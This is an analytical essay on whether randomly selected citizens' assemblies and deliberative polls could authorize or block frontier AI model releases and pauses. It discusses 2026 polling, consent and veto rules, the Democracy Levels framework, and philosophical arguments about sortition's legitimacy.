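# Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls as authorization for frontier AI decisions

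## Randomly selected panels and the decisions at stake

Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls consult the public by picking ordinary people at random, giving them time and information to study a question, and then collecting their judgment. Governments have used them on issues such as abortion law and climate policy. Proposals to use them for artificial intelligence go back at least to an article in Fortune (2023) and have since become more ambitious. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, call for a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments to set the speed at which the most advanced systems improve.

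Suppose a company has finished testing a model more capable than anything on the market and plans to release it next month. Or its managers want to halt training of the next model because of worrying test results, but the investors object. Someone proposes that a panel of the public, chosen by lottery, should decide. Would the panel's approval give the company a right to proceed that it lacked before, and would a refusal oblige it to stop?

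### How a panel works

Sortition means choosing people for a public task by lottery, as is done for trial juries. Here, "panel" means any group chosen this way that learns about a question, discusses it and reports a judgment.

A body called the convenor sets up the panel and frames its question. It first invites a large number of people at random, by post, phone or text message, and most of them do not reply. The organisers then hold a second lottery among those who do, weighted so that the final group matches the population on traits such as age, sex, region and education. The members receive written briefing material and can usually question experts who disagree with one another. They discuss the question in small groups, often with a facilitator who keeps confident members from dominating. At the end they vote or fill in a questionnaire, and the convenor receives a report of the result.

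Taiwan ran a panel of this sort in 2024 on fraudulent online advertisements that used AI-made fakes. The government did not want to censor from the top down, so, according to Tang, the organisers texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what the country should do. They chose a statistically representative group of 447 people and put them at 44 online tables of ten. Tang says an AI system at each table transcribed and summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and limited interruptions to five seconds. A table could put forward only ideas that everyone there could live with.

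That last rule had a consequence which Tang counts as a virtue: the most drastic proposals never got past the table. On online fraud this may well be right. On a frontier model it would matter a great deal, because "never release this" and "release it tomorrow" are both drastic, and a rule of this kind would probably screen out the two of them and leave some form of conditional release. Whoever designs the discussion has some influence over the answer before anyone has sat down. (Both accounts of the Taiwanese panel come from Tang, who helped to run it.)

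### Assemblies, juries and deliberative polls

A citizens' assembly has roughly 40 to 200 members, who meet over weeks or months and vote on recommendations. The European Union's Conference on the Future of Europe, held in 2021 and 2022, was at the upper end, with four panels of 200 people each, according to Fortune. A citizens' jury does much the same, usually with 12 to 30 people over a few days.

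A deliberative poll, by contrast, estimates what the public would think about a subject if it had the chance to learn about it and debate it. The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the method in the late 1980s as an improvement on the ordinary opinion poll. Organisers survey a random sample, give the same people balanced briefing material and time for discussion, and then ask them the same questions again. The first survey records raw opinion, as an ordinary poll would, and the second records considered opinion. Participants don't have to reach agreement, and an evenly divided sample is a valid result.

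Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls give the convenor different kinds of results. If a hundred people considered whether a company should release a model that is unusually good at breaking into computer systems, an assembly might vote 78 to 22 to release it only to vetted security firms, with a review after six months. The members would have written that option themselves, and none of them may have had it in mind when they began. In a deliberative poll, they would answer questions that the organisers had written in advance, and the results would be percentages, say 55% in favour of release before the briefing and 41% after it. An assembly can therefore give a decision-maker a recommendation to adopt. A poll measures opinion more cleanly, because its members are under no pressure to converge, but somebody else has to turn the percentages into a decision.

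Real panels do not always fit one type. Taiwan's had more members than a normal assembly, and it looked for consent table by table.

In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) put the number of citizens' assemblies, citizens' juries and related forums worldwide at over 1,000. They write for DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes such panels. The total includes panels for schools, museums, banks and pension funds as well as governments, so it measures how much practice organisers have had and is weak evidence of how often panels have held power. Chwalisz and colleagues also concede that the method is expensive, slow and hard to scale, which is a problem for anyone who wants to apply it to an industry that releases new models every few weeks.

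### Who decides about frontier models now

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write, program, analyse and carry out tasks on a computer. Because a model at the frontier in one year is ordinary in the next, a panel would have to approve a particular model, or a set of conditions for models above some level of ability, rather than approve "frontier AI" once and for all.

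Release also happens in stages. A company trains a model, uses it internally, perhaps gives it to selected customers, and then opens it to the public. The company can stop at any stage. A pause is a deliberate halt to training, release or internal use, for one model or a whole class of them.

Companies make most of these choices. Their staff test the model, compare the results with thresholds the company wrote, and pass the matter to executives. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down and promised to let outside evaluators work inside his company. OpenAI made the same promise within hours. Landemore and Tang point out that the companies would still engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds they apply. According to *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, an opinion article in The Business Times, nine of the twelve leading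 AI companies had set levels at which a model warrants caution, then shifted them as competition grew. OpenAI's pause in training its latest models in September 2026, reported by the Associated Press, was also the company's own decision.

The European Union has its AI Act, and Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) notes that California's governor has told state authorities to draw up safety proposals, possibly including a "kill switch" for frontier models. But in the United States, where the leading Western developers are, little of this binds a company that wants to release a model. President Trump's June executive order provides for government access to frontier models only on a voluntary basis, according to a Project Syndicate commentary that The Business Times (2026) carried in Chinese translation. White House adviser David Sacks told the companies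 they were free to slow down by themselves if they thought it necessary, according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), an opinion piece by the campaign group Eumans. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, which considers the situation after the November 2026 midterm elections, podcast host Rob Wiblin judged that AI regulation had so far interfered with company activities as little as possible.

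The Project Syndicate commentary goes further and claims that private firms in no other part of the economy may assess the risk of their own products and decide whether to release them. This is too strong, since manufacturers of most consumer goods do that and can be held liable in court afterwards. Medicines and airliners are a better comparison because a public authority must approve them before release. The case for a panel needs the premise that frontier models should be treated like medicines and airliners, and also a reason why a randomly selected group, rather than a regulator, should approve them.

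### What pollsters found in 2026

American pollsters have asked nearly the same question all year, whether AI is developing too quickly, too slowly, or at about the right pace. The February figures come from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and the early-summer figures from YouGov (2026), which polls for *The Economist*. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the results of a late-September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Labow rounds the share answering "about the right pace" to "a quarter"; the exact figure is in the Associated Press story, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

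| Pollster, dates of interviews | Too quickly | About right | Too slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| AP-NORC (Labow), 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The first column is steady despite how much happened between February and September. One reading is higher, at 71%, from an Economist/YouGov poll that Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) covered in mid-May. A few weeks later the same pollster found 65%, but two polls are not enough to tell whether opinion moved or the samples differed. Wiblin cites 67% "too quickly" and 2% "too slowly" without naming the poll.

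The other columns vary more, perhaps partly because the polls differ in how many people they recorded as unsure. Pew recorded 16% as not sure. The AP-NORC answers add up to 99%, which leaves almost no room for unsure respondents, and some of them may have chosen "about right" or "too slowly" instead.

CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development, but very few want to stop it completely. Respondents thought that companies and the government should manage the technology together. In an October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 57% called AI bad for society and a third saw a high risk of human extinction from its growth, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

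*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI, and half of respondents said AI was moving too fast. Alex Bores's new organisation commissioned the poll, and the AI industry had opposed Bores in his failed run for Congress. The poll also gave voters an easy choice by setting the public against billionaires.

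Nearly all these numbers are American. The eleven-country survey that Social Europe describes found that majorities in every country supported an independent authority to regulate generative AI, but its interviews date from spring 2024.

### Why a poll is not an authorization

Even if about two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too quickly, a poll recording that opinion is not a public decision, so a panel would do more than repeat the question at greater expense. An authorization is a decision that gives an actor a right to act which it would otherwise lack. A person who tells an interviewer that AI is moving too fast has not decided anything. She has no power over the outcome, the company has not agreed to be bound by her answer, and she will never have to defend it.

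The respondents were also answering a different question, so the 64% can't be converted into a yes or no on next month's release. "Is AI developing too quickly?" doesn't mention a model, test results or an alternative. Someone who believes the industry as a whole is reckless can still favour releasing one well-tested model that helps hospitals, and someone content with the general pace can be horrified by one product.

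Wording also affects poll results. In the same month as the CBS poll, Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would halt advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules, and would permanently ban "superintelligent" systems. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68% supported it and 25% were opposed. Strictly speaking, this does not contradict the CBS result, since a temporary halt is not a complete stop. But one side can now cite a poll to tell Congress that voters want a pause, and the other can cite a poll to say that hardly anyone wants to stop. The Sanders-Casar question also combined the two measures, so voters who wanted the ban but disliked the pause had no way to say so.

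Poll respondents can also support goals that conflict. The CBS respondents wanted AI development to slow down, but most of them also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. Perhaps both are possible if China slows as well, but respondents don't have to work that out in a telephone or online interview. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that when Fox News asked voters to choose in December 2025, 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred speed to stay ahead of countries like China. The same voters did not agree on who should regulate AI. A panel that has to write a recommendation would find it harder to leave either the trade-off or the choice of regulator unresolved.

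It is also unclear how much thought people gave their answers. Survey researchers worry about pseudo-opinions, which people make up on the spot because someone has asked. In the poll that Gold reported, AI came last on a list of 13 issues that voters cared about. Wiblin ranks it higher, as maybe the fourth or fifth driver of the November result, so interest may have grown over the autumn. Answers may also be starting to follow party lines. In YouGov's early-summer poll, 66% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats said "too quickly". In the later AP-NORC poll, the figures were 54% and 76%, and by then Trump had publicly dismissed the calls for a slowdown. The two pollsters use different methods, so the wider gap suggests a partisan shift but does not establish one.

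Polls still have some value, even if, as the law professor Kevin Frazier (2026) says in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, they provide "only broad indicators" of how the public may judge particular proposals. Pollsters with different clients and methods keep finding that a clear majority is uneasy about the pace of AI development and that almost nobody wants it to go faster. These findings would be hard to reconcile with a company's claim that the public tacitly consents to its schedule.

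A deliberative poll would answer several of these complaints, because its members would be briefed on a concrete question and argue about it for some hours before anyone counted their answers. It would not answer the first complaint. Without a mandate, meaning a stated task and a commitment from somebody about what effect their result will have, five hundred well-informed people produce a better measurement of opinion, but the company can still release the model whatever the result.

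## Advising, setting limits, consenting and vetoing

A panel's mandate has to state what effect its result will have. A promise to "give the public a say" does not specify this, and for a frontier model it could refer to any of five powers.

An advisory panel reports its judgment to a company or government, which can then do as it likes. The convenor can promise to reply in public, even by a fixed date, but this does not give the panel the right to decide.

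A panel can also set limits in advance. It writes conditions for a whole class of future decisions, and a company that stays within them doesn't need the panel's approval for each one. For example, a panel might decide that no company may release a model to the general public if outside testers have got it to break into a bank's network unaided. The members never see the individual model, so somebody else, probably a regulator or a testing body, has to apply the limit.

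Under a consent rule, the company may not release a model until the panel approves it, whereas a veto rule lets the company release the model unless the panel rejects it, usually within a fixed period after the company announces its plans. A panel with a veto can't order the company to do anything, but a company that fears a veto will often offer better terms.

Lastly, a panel can review a decision after the company has acted on it. Depending on its mandate, the panel can publish a verdict, demand changes or order the company to withdraw the model.

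Of these powers, only consent is always an authorization, because it gives the company a right it did not have. A company that faces a veto already has the right and can lose it. A panel's limits permit some actions if a ban was in force, but restrict the company if it was previously free to act.

### When the panel is silent

If every member of a panel votes, a consent rule can have the same effect as a veto rule. Suppose a release needs 75 yes votes from a panel of 100. Then 26 no votes are enough to stop it, just as if any 26 members could veto it. In general, requiring the consent of *q* members out of *n* has the same effect as letting any *n* − *q* + 1 of them veto.

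A panel may be unable to vote because its convenor has run out of money, too few people have accepted the invitation, or the company hasn't sent the test results it promised. If the panel hasn't voted, a company that needs its consent can't release the model, but a company subject only to its veto can do so once the objection period ends.

The default also determines who gains from delay. A company that needs consent has a strong reason to hand over its documents early and answer questions quickly, while a company facing a veto does better if it delivers thousands of pages just before the deadline. A veto therefore gives the panel little power unless the time limit starts only once the panel has the documents it needs. Under a consent rule, a government could ban a model without saying so by never funding the panel. A deadline for convening the panel would address this.

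Requiring a large majority widens the gap between a consent rule and a veto rule. If a 100-member panel needs 75 yes votes to consent, or 75 no votes to veto, then 26 to 74 yes votes would block the release under the consent rule but permit it under the veto rule. A seriously divided panel will nearly always land in that range.

### Who can give a panel its power

Choosing a panel by lottery may give it moral authority but not legal power, so the panel has to get its power from somebody who already controls the release.

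A legislature can give a panel the most power. It can make it an offence to release a model above some level of ability without the panel's consent, and this rule binds even companies that never agreed to it. A licence condition is more flexible but depends on a statute that requires developers to hold a licence. The licensing authority could then make the panel's consent a condition and withdraw the licence from any company that went ahead without it. A panel could also ask for licensing. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) points out that a public with real control over AI might choose to license particular actors to use or study high-risk systems instead of opening them to everybody.

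A company can also bind itself. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) draws a comparison with the finance committee of an American company's board, which gets its authority from the corporate charter, the bylaws and board resolutions. A company could give a panel authority over releases in the same way. But whoever wrote the charter can usually rewrite it, so the panel would also need a say over amendments. Otherwise, the company could take away the panel's authority at the first serious disagreement.

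Procurement is the mildest way to give a panel's decision force. A government can refuse to buy any model the panel has not approved. The company can still release the model and loses only the government's business, which may or may not be enough to influence it.

A panel whose result the convenor may ignore is advisory, whatever its mandate calls it. Ovadya and colleagues distinguish an organisation's commitment to follow a decision from its technical and legal ability to bind itself to do so. The French president promised to pass on a climate assembly's proposals unfiltered, but there was nothing to enforce that promise. Such promises still have some effect because journalists and opponents can quote them, and a duty to publish reasons makes it awkward to reject a recommendation without good ones. But the panel's influence then depends on how much embarrassment the convenor will tolerate,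 which is likely to be quite a lot when a major release is at stake.

### The Democracy Levels framework

Ovadya and colleagues rank arrangements by how much power a "unilateral authority" (a company, government or other body that can decide alone) has handed over to a democratic process. They took the idea from the autonomy levels for self-driving cars, which are based on how much of the driving the car does instead of the human. Their running example is a set of rules on how far an AI system may go in persuading people.

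| Level | What the democratic process does | The rules on AI persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The authority writes the rules alone |
| 1 | Informs the decision | A panel makes recommendations, and the authority interprets them and writes the rules |
| 2 | Specifies a complete decision | A panel writes the rules, which apply as written unless the authority amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed beforehand |
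| 3 | Binds the authority | A panel writes the rules and the authority can't veto them, unless a process set up earlier finds them infeasible |
| 4 | Starts automatically | As at level 3, and a panel must convene whenever a set condition is met, such as a model being about to go into use |
| 5 | Governs itself | Democratic bodies also decide when panels convene and how they work, under checks and balances |

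The step from level 1 to level 2 matters because it reduces the authority's discretion. At level 1 the authority can interpret "take care with vulnerable users" however it likes, but at level 2 the text is finished and takes effect unless the authority vetoes it. Here the authority holds the veto, the reverse of the panel veto described above. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that a company might put its release decisions at level 2 and its written specification for model behavior at level 4. For a valuable model, level 2 would probably constrain the company only as much as the criteria restrict its power to override.

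At level 3 the company can't override the panel, but it still chooses when to convene one, so it could hold a binding vote on a minor product and release an important model without one. Level 4 closes this gap. A panel's power can also expire. In one example, a level 3 panel's decisions bind the company for two years, or until a model passes a particular benchmark.

The levels do not distinguish consent from veto, since either could be at level 3 or 4. The difference matters little for persuasion rules, because the old rules stay in force if a panel fails to agree on new ones. But an unreleased model has no old rule to fall back on, so the mandate must specify whether a panel's failure to agree counts as approval or refusal.

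One company can also be at several levels at once, and may well give up control of small decisions while keeping the large ones. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions on individual posts, which Ovadya and colleagues place at level 4, while its opinions on Meta's general policies are advisory, at level 1. They add that Meta did not design the board to be representative.

Ovadya and colleagues don't claim that a higher level is always better. If members are poorly informed or the sample is skewed, a binding process commits the authority to a bad decision. They therefore provide a form, the "democratic system card", for judging how much power a given process should have. It covers the quality of the process, the authority's readiness to delegate and outsiders' trust.

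One sample card describes a hypothetical citizens' assembly on AI in the United Kingdom, though it describes parts of the assembly as if it had already met. A lottery selects 100 members to match the population on geography, age, gender, education and home ownership. They spend 60 hours over six full days and four evenings considering how the country should address the risks of AI persuasion. Organisers set the initial scope, and independent facilitators run the discussions. The government agrees to reply publicly and to present the recommendations to Parliament. An independent body reports on how far ministers carry out the recommendations, but it has limited powers to hold ministers to account.

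By the definitions above, this assembly advises. The government promises to implement recommendations as far as possible only if it has accepted them in principle, so it is free to reject the rest. According to the card, Parliament could in theory make such an assembly's decisions binding, but that is outside the scope of the example. Advocates of the method designed this imaginary case themselves and still gave the panel the weakest role, presumably because they wanted the case to be realistic.

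### Collective consent for data

Data protection law already uses the word "consent", and *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a randomly selected "consent assembly" give it on everybody's behalf. Websites ask each visitor to agree to data collection, but few people pay close attention to the notices. Many photos also show people who never had an account on the site and could not have agreed.

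A regulator or company would submit a written request explaining the planned use of the data, the reasons for it and its likely impact. Members would hear from the companies and from independent experts, then accept the request, accept it with conditions or refuse it. After a refusal, the applicant would have to change the proposal and put it to another assembly. To limit the number of assemblies, each would rule on a purpose, such as improving websites, rather than on individual companies.

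Kyi and colleagues work through two invented cases. In one, a start-up offers to pay online platforms for their users' images to train an image generator. The users had agreed to "sharing data with third parties" before such generators existed. The assembly includes people who never used the platforms, and the data protection authority convenes a separate assembly of women and racialised people because AI systems have harmed these groups before. The main assembly refuses because users could not have foreseen this use when they agreed. Nobody has held a consent assembly yet, so the case shows how the procedure would run but is not evidence of what real members would decide.

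They also suggest passing on only those recommendations that at least 75% of members support. Panels often reach that level of agreement. In a study they cite, three quarters of the policies that panels proposed had the support of more than 90% of members. But panel members usually revise their own proposals until most of them can accept the result. Members have less room to do this when they vote yes or no on a company's request, although they regain some if they can attach conditions to their consent.

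This is probably not consent in the strict sense. Kyi and colleagues would let regulators and companies depart from an assembly's recommendation if they explained why and considered holding another assembly, so the recommendation would be advice. Elsewhere they imagine a law that would give assemblies real power by obliging businesses to apply the assemblies' decisions. They also suggest recording the decisions as codes of conduct under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which would come with an enforcement mechanism.

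The main argument for the proposal carries over well to model releases. Collective consent makes sense where harm falls on people who never agreed to it and can't all be asked, such as patients whose hospital is paralysed by an attacker using a new model. Ruling on purposes also carries over, because a panel could consent to a class of models or uses instead of meeting about every product.

Under the European regulation, a company needs a legal ground to process personal data, and an assembly's consent can provide one. But in the United States, a company may generally release a model without anyone's permission. Until a legislature changes that, a panel's consent or refusal doesn't affect the company's legal right to release a model.

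The right to opt out doesn't carry over to release decisions either. Kyi and colleagues accept that collective decisions reduce individual autonomy, and reply in part that people who disagree could withdraw from the arrangement. People can take their data out of a scheme, but they can't opt out of living alongside a released model. A panel that rules on releases would therefore have more power over people who disagree than a consent assembly, so it needs a better justification.

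A company allowed to reapply after a refusal could eventually win approval by chance. Suppose that 55% of the public would oppose a release after hearing the evidence, and that each panel is a fresh random sample of 100 people deciding by simple majority. Each panel would then have roughly a 13% chance of approving the release, and a company that could try five times would have a slightly better than even chance of at least one approval. Requiring 75 votes reduces that chance to practically nothing, which is a good reason to keep the requirement if companies can reapply.

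### "Strong public buy-in"

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of AI, published its Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories call for a prohibition on developing AI that can outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. According to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the ban would stay until most scientists agree that developers can build such a system safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which trade unions, religious organisations and campaign groups endorsed in March 2026, sets the same two conditions for ending a pause on superintelligence, according to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

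This is a consent rule, because the ban stays in place unless the public agrees to lift it. But the Statement does not specify who would ask the public, which country's public it means, how many people would have to agree or whether they could change their minds. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, called it "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". That describes only the first condition. Under the second, a system that every scientist considered safe would still be illegal if the public did not want it.

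The nearest thing to a procedure is a poll that the institute released with the Statement. In it, 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, which counts everyone who did not choose the status quo, presumably including the undecided, as opposed to a race. If a poll can show that buy-in is missing, a later poll could presumably show that it exists. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the Statement, remembers hearing when he worked at OpenAI that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI", or people would not let it be built. An advertising campaign might satisfy a condition measured by polls, but it would be less likely to persuade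 a panel that also hears from critics.

The lack of a procedure caused an argument at the time, which thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* recounts from the signatories' side. The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that any workable version of the ban "would not feel nice to sign", because stopping everyone would take a global body with enormous power. He would not have spoken up about a plain "never", but "until proven safe" worried him because he could not see how existing research would proceed under it. The writer Scott Alexander replied that people may state a goal first and work out a plan later. Tegmark pointed out that reformers called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement.

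Tegmark's comparison with the ban on child labour is a good defence of starting a ban on loose terms, because legislators and courts can settle the borderline cases later. It gives little support for ending a ban on loose terms, because the child labour ban has no clause under which it lapses once the public accepts the practice. Somebody would have to declare that buy-in for superintelligence existed, and whoever had that job would in effect hold the power of consent. If nobody had it, the ban would be permanent. One of thezvi's readers suspected that it would be, and doubted that any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met the two conditions.

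*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in September on bills on the subject in the United States and Britain. The halt in the American bill, known as Sanders-Casar, would last until the country has established safety regulations, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), so anyone can check whether the condition for ending it has been met. The British bill would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent systems. It is a private member's bill without government backing, due for its second reading on 13 November 2026, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes it as unlikely to get much further.

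A panel could supply the procedure that the Statement lacks. A statute might end the prohibition only if a panel of a given size, convened by a named body after scientists have reported, approves by at least 75%. It might also require a new panel to confirm the approval two years later. This process would be slow, and signatories might well dislike it, but it would make clear what they were asking for.

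### The same vote under each power

Suppose a company wants to open a new model to the public on 1 March. A panel of 100 members studies the test results and votes 60 to 40 in favour. The table shows the outcome if the panel needs 51 votes to adopt a limit, consent, veto or order a withdrawal, if it needs 75, and if it never votes.

| Power | 60–40 in favour, 51 needed | 60–40 in favour, 75 needed | No vote |
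|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Company decides | Company decides | Company decides |
| Set limits in advance | Company may release if the model meets the limit | No limit, so company decides | No limit, so company decides |
| Consent | Company may release | Company may not release | Company may not release |
| Veto | Company may release | Company may release | Company may release |
| Review afterwards | Model stays available | Model stays available | Model stays available |

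In the limits row, the panel would have voted months earlier, on a rule instead of this model. Suppose the rule allowed such models to be released if they passed certain outside tests, and the 40 opponents found it too lax. If adoption takes 75 votes, the opponents defeat the rule and leave the company with no limit at all, the outcome they least wanted. A mandate to set limits should therefore state what applies if the panel can't agree.

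With 60 votes in favour, the release is forbidden only if the company needs the consent of 75 members. If 60 members vote against it, a company that asked for advice may still go ahead, but one that needs consent may not, whether the threshold is 51 or 75. A veto stops the release if it takes 51 votes but not if it takes 75, so under the higher threshold the company may release a model that a clear majority of the panel rejected.

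If 51 votes were enough to withdraw a model, 60 votes against it in a review would lead to its withdrawal, but the order works only if the company still controls the model. A company that runs the model on its own computers can switch it off. If it has published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, copies will be on other people's machines. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to academic researchers and others it approved case by case. Seger and colleagues recount that someone leaked them within about a week, and anyone could then download them.

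## Whether selection by lottery gives a right to decide

A statute can make a panel's vote binding on a company, but people can still ask why they should respect the vote. Calling a body "legitimate" can mean that it has a right to decide, which gives people a reason to go along with its decisions even when they think a particular one is mistaken. It can also mean simply that people accept what it decides. A court that protects a hated minority can have a right to decide even if the public rejects its rulings, and people can accept the decisions of a popular dictator who has no right to make them.

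In survey research, James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien found that people were more willing to accept a citizens' assembly's result if they saw its members as people like themselves, even after allowing for whether they liked the result. Respondents also wanted the panel to include members of the opposing side. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that such findings can't show whether people ought to defer to a panel, because only the quality of the arguments can settle that.

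A developer that wants to release a model has a commercial interest in having the release accepted, and a panel with no right to decide might still secure that acceptance. The arguments that selection by lottery gives a panel the right to decide therefore need to be examined separately from whether people accept its decisions.

### An equal chance of selection

People who have to live under a decision have equal claims to take part in making it, but they can't all spend weeks on every question. Choosing participants by lottery respects those claims because everyone has the same chance of being selected. Landemore (2020), in *Open Democracy*, argues partly from this idea for a system of government in which randomly selected citizens make the laws instead of elected politicians.

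Before the draw, a lottery gives each adult the same expected share of a decision as a referendum with full turnout. In a country of 50 million adults, a panel of 100 gives each adult a 1 in 500,000 chance of holding one hundredth of the votes, which is an expected share of one fifty-millionth. After the draw, however, 100 people have all the votes. Taking turns would do little to change this, since even ten such panels a year for sixty years would include only about one adult in 800.

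Thomas Christiano, a philosopher who grounds democratic authority in public equality, thinks equal odds of selection are not enough. On his view, citizens must be able to see that their institutions treat them as equals, and an equal vote lets them see this. This matters most where people disagree in good faith about values. In his remarks on Lafont's work, *The Possibility of Democratic Participation* (2020), he describes that disagreement as reaching almost everything except the most abstract principles. A defender of the lottery can answer that everyone can see a fair draw too. That is a good answer for allocating a scarce good, such as a kidney, but people selected for a panel gain power over the others, who don't even get to cast a losing vote.

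Two critics make a related point in *Representing and Being Represented in Turn* (Mansbridge, Cohen and colleagues 2022), a symposium on Landemore's book. Daniela Cammack, who studies ancient Greek democracy, argues that when anyone may attend a meeting, we can fairly infer that those who stay at home are content to leave the decision to others. A lottery doesn't support that inference, since the draw may have left out people who badly wanted to come. Peter Stone objects that under Landemore's system the people never act as a body. Landemore replies that the legitimacy of the whole system does require mass referendums, though she is unsure how often. She would let citizens trigger one by collecting signatures.

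Even Landemore doesn't think selection by lottery alone gives an assembly the right to decide. If the same standard applies to the assembly she and Tang proposed for setting the pace of AI, it would need the backing of a public vote. But an assembly independent of all national governments has no obvious electorate for such a vote.

### Members who resemble the public

Another argument starts from who the members are:

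1. A panel chosen by lottery resembles the public.
2. People who resemble a given citizen would, after studying a question, judge it as she would have done.
3. She has a reason to accept a judgment that she would have reached herself.

Fishkin argues that if a sample starts out with the same opinions as the public as a whole, its opinions after deliberation are good evidence of what the public would think if it deliberated too. He concludes that a deliberative poll has "a strong basis for representing the considered judgments of the people".

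Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, grants for the sake of argument that the sample is accurate. She also finds it plausible that ordinary citizens are less likely than politicians or lobbyists to have hidden agendas. But she objects to the claim that the panel will judge as a given citizen would, because an accurate sample of a divided society is also divided. Someone who trusts Oxfam on poverty can't also trust the opposite advice from the Chamber of Commerce, and a representative panel contains people who would side with each. That person could read the panel's papers to find out which side won and why, but would then be trusting their own judgment instead of the panel's.

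Lafont calls accepting the result anyway "blind deference", the central charge of her book *Democracy without Shortcuts*. She considers deference blind when a person has no reason to expect the decision to match the one she would make herself on reflection. Her example is a voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin. Someone who knows nothing about computer security can defer to an expert without doing so blindly, if the expert shares her aims. But deference to a panel can be blind even when a person believes the panel is likely to be right, since a correct decision may go against her values.

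Lafont goes too far when she says that people have no more reason to identify with a panel's majority than with its minority. If an accurate panel splits 70 to 30, a woman who knows of nothing that sets her apart from the average citizen has a 70% chance of being someone who would have voted with the majority. Lafont accepts similar reasoning elsewhere, when she agrees with the philosopher Robert Goodin that someone who defers to majorities because this will get her what she wants most often is not deferring blindly. Lafont's objection is much stronger for people who know they are unusual in a relevant way. A translator who expects the model to take her job and a man who believes advanced AI may kill everybody both have better evidence of how they would have voted than the overall split.

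Fishkin's version doesn't depend on any individual's match with the majority, but it has another weakness. Briefing is meant to change what members think, so the more it succeeds, the less they resemble the public. The political scientist John Parkinson has observed that they come to resemble experts. Lafont regards it as usurpation if the panel then claims to speak as "the people" against what people actually think.

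Fishkin, as Lafont understands him, replies that good deliberation by the whole public is usually unrealistic, so a panel with direct access to decision-makers is the second-best option, and a panel without it is "mere talk". This is a good reason for decision-makers to take informed opinion seriously, but it doesn't show that people with uninformed opinions have lost their claim to decide. Lafont points out that if it did, it would also count against letting them vote in elections.

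Mark Warren, writing with Michael MacKenzie and later with John Gastil, proposes a more modest role for panels, as trusted proxies. Most people have no time to study most issues, so in a referendum they could follow a panel's advice, much as they now follow a party or a newspaper. Unlike those, the panel wouldn't be seeking votes or sales. Lafont accepts shortcuts that help people make up their own minds, but objects when people adopt the view of the panel's majority without examining its reasons. Even if Warren is right, people do nothing wrong by ignoring a proxy's advice, so this kind of trust can't oblige a company or a dissenting citizen to obey.

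### Diverse groups as better judges

Landemore also argues that varied groups reason well and that a lottery produces a more varied group than an election. She relies partly on a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability". In their model, people search for the best of many possible solutions using different methods, so where one person gets stuck, another may see an improvement. Under certain conditions, a random group from a large pool of capable people beats a group of the best individual performers, because the best performers tend to use similar methods and get stuck in the same places.

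The philosopher Joshua Cohen notes in the symposium that the result holds only if everybody shares the same goal, and people in a political dispute may not. Two panel members can agree that a model would speed up drug research and has a 1% chance of helping someone cause a disaster, and still vote differently because one of them gives the disaster more weight. Variety may well help the panel work out how a criminal could use the model, but the theorem doesn't show that variety helps it decide whether the risk is worth taking.

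Lafont's more basic objection is that if a panel's right to decide comes from making good decisions, there is no reason to limit it to a copy of the population. The convenor could add foreign experts, or exclude people with a strong bias, as courts do when they select juries. An exact miniature of the public is very unlikely to always be the best group. Landemore could reply that a panel only has to judge better than other representative bodies, such as parliaments. This reply avoids the comparison with experts, but makes her case depend again on the members' resemblance to the public.

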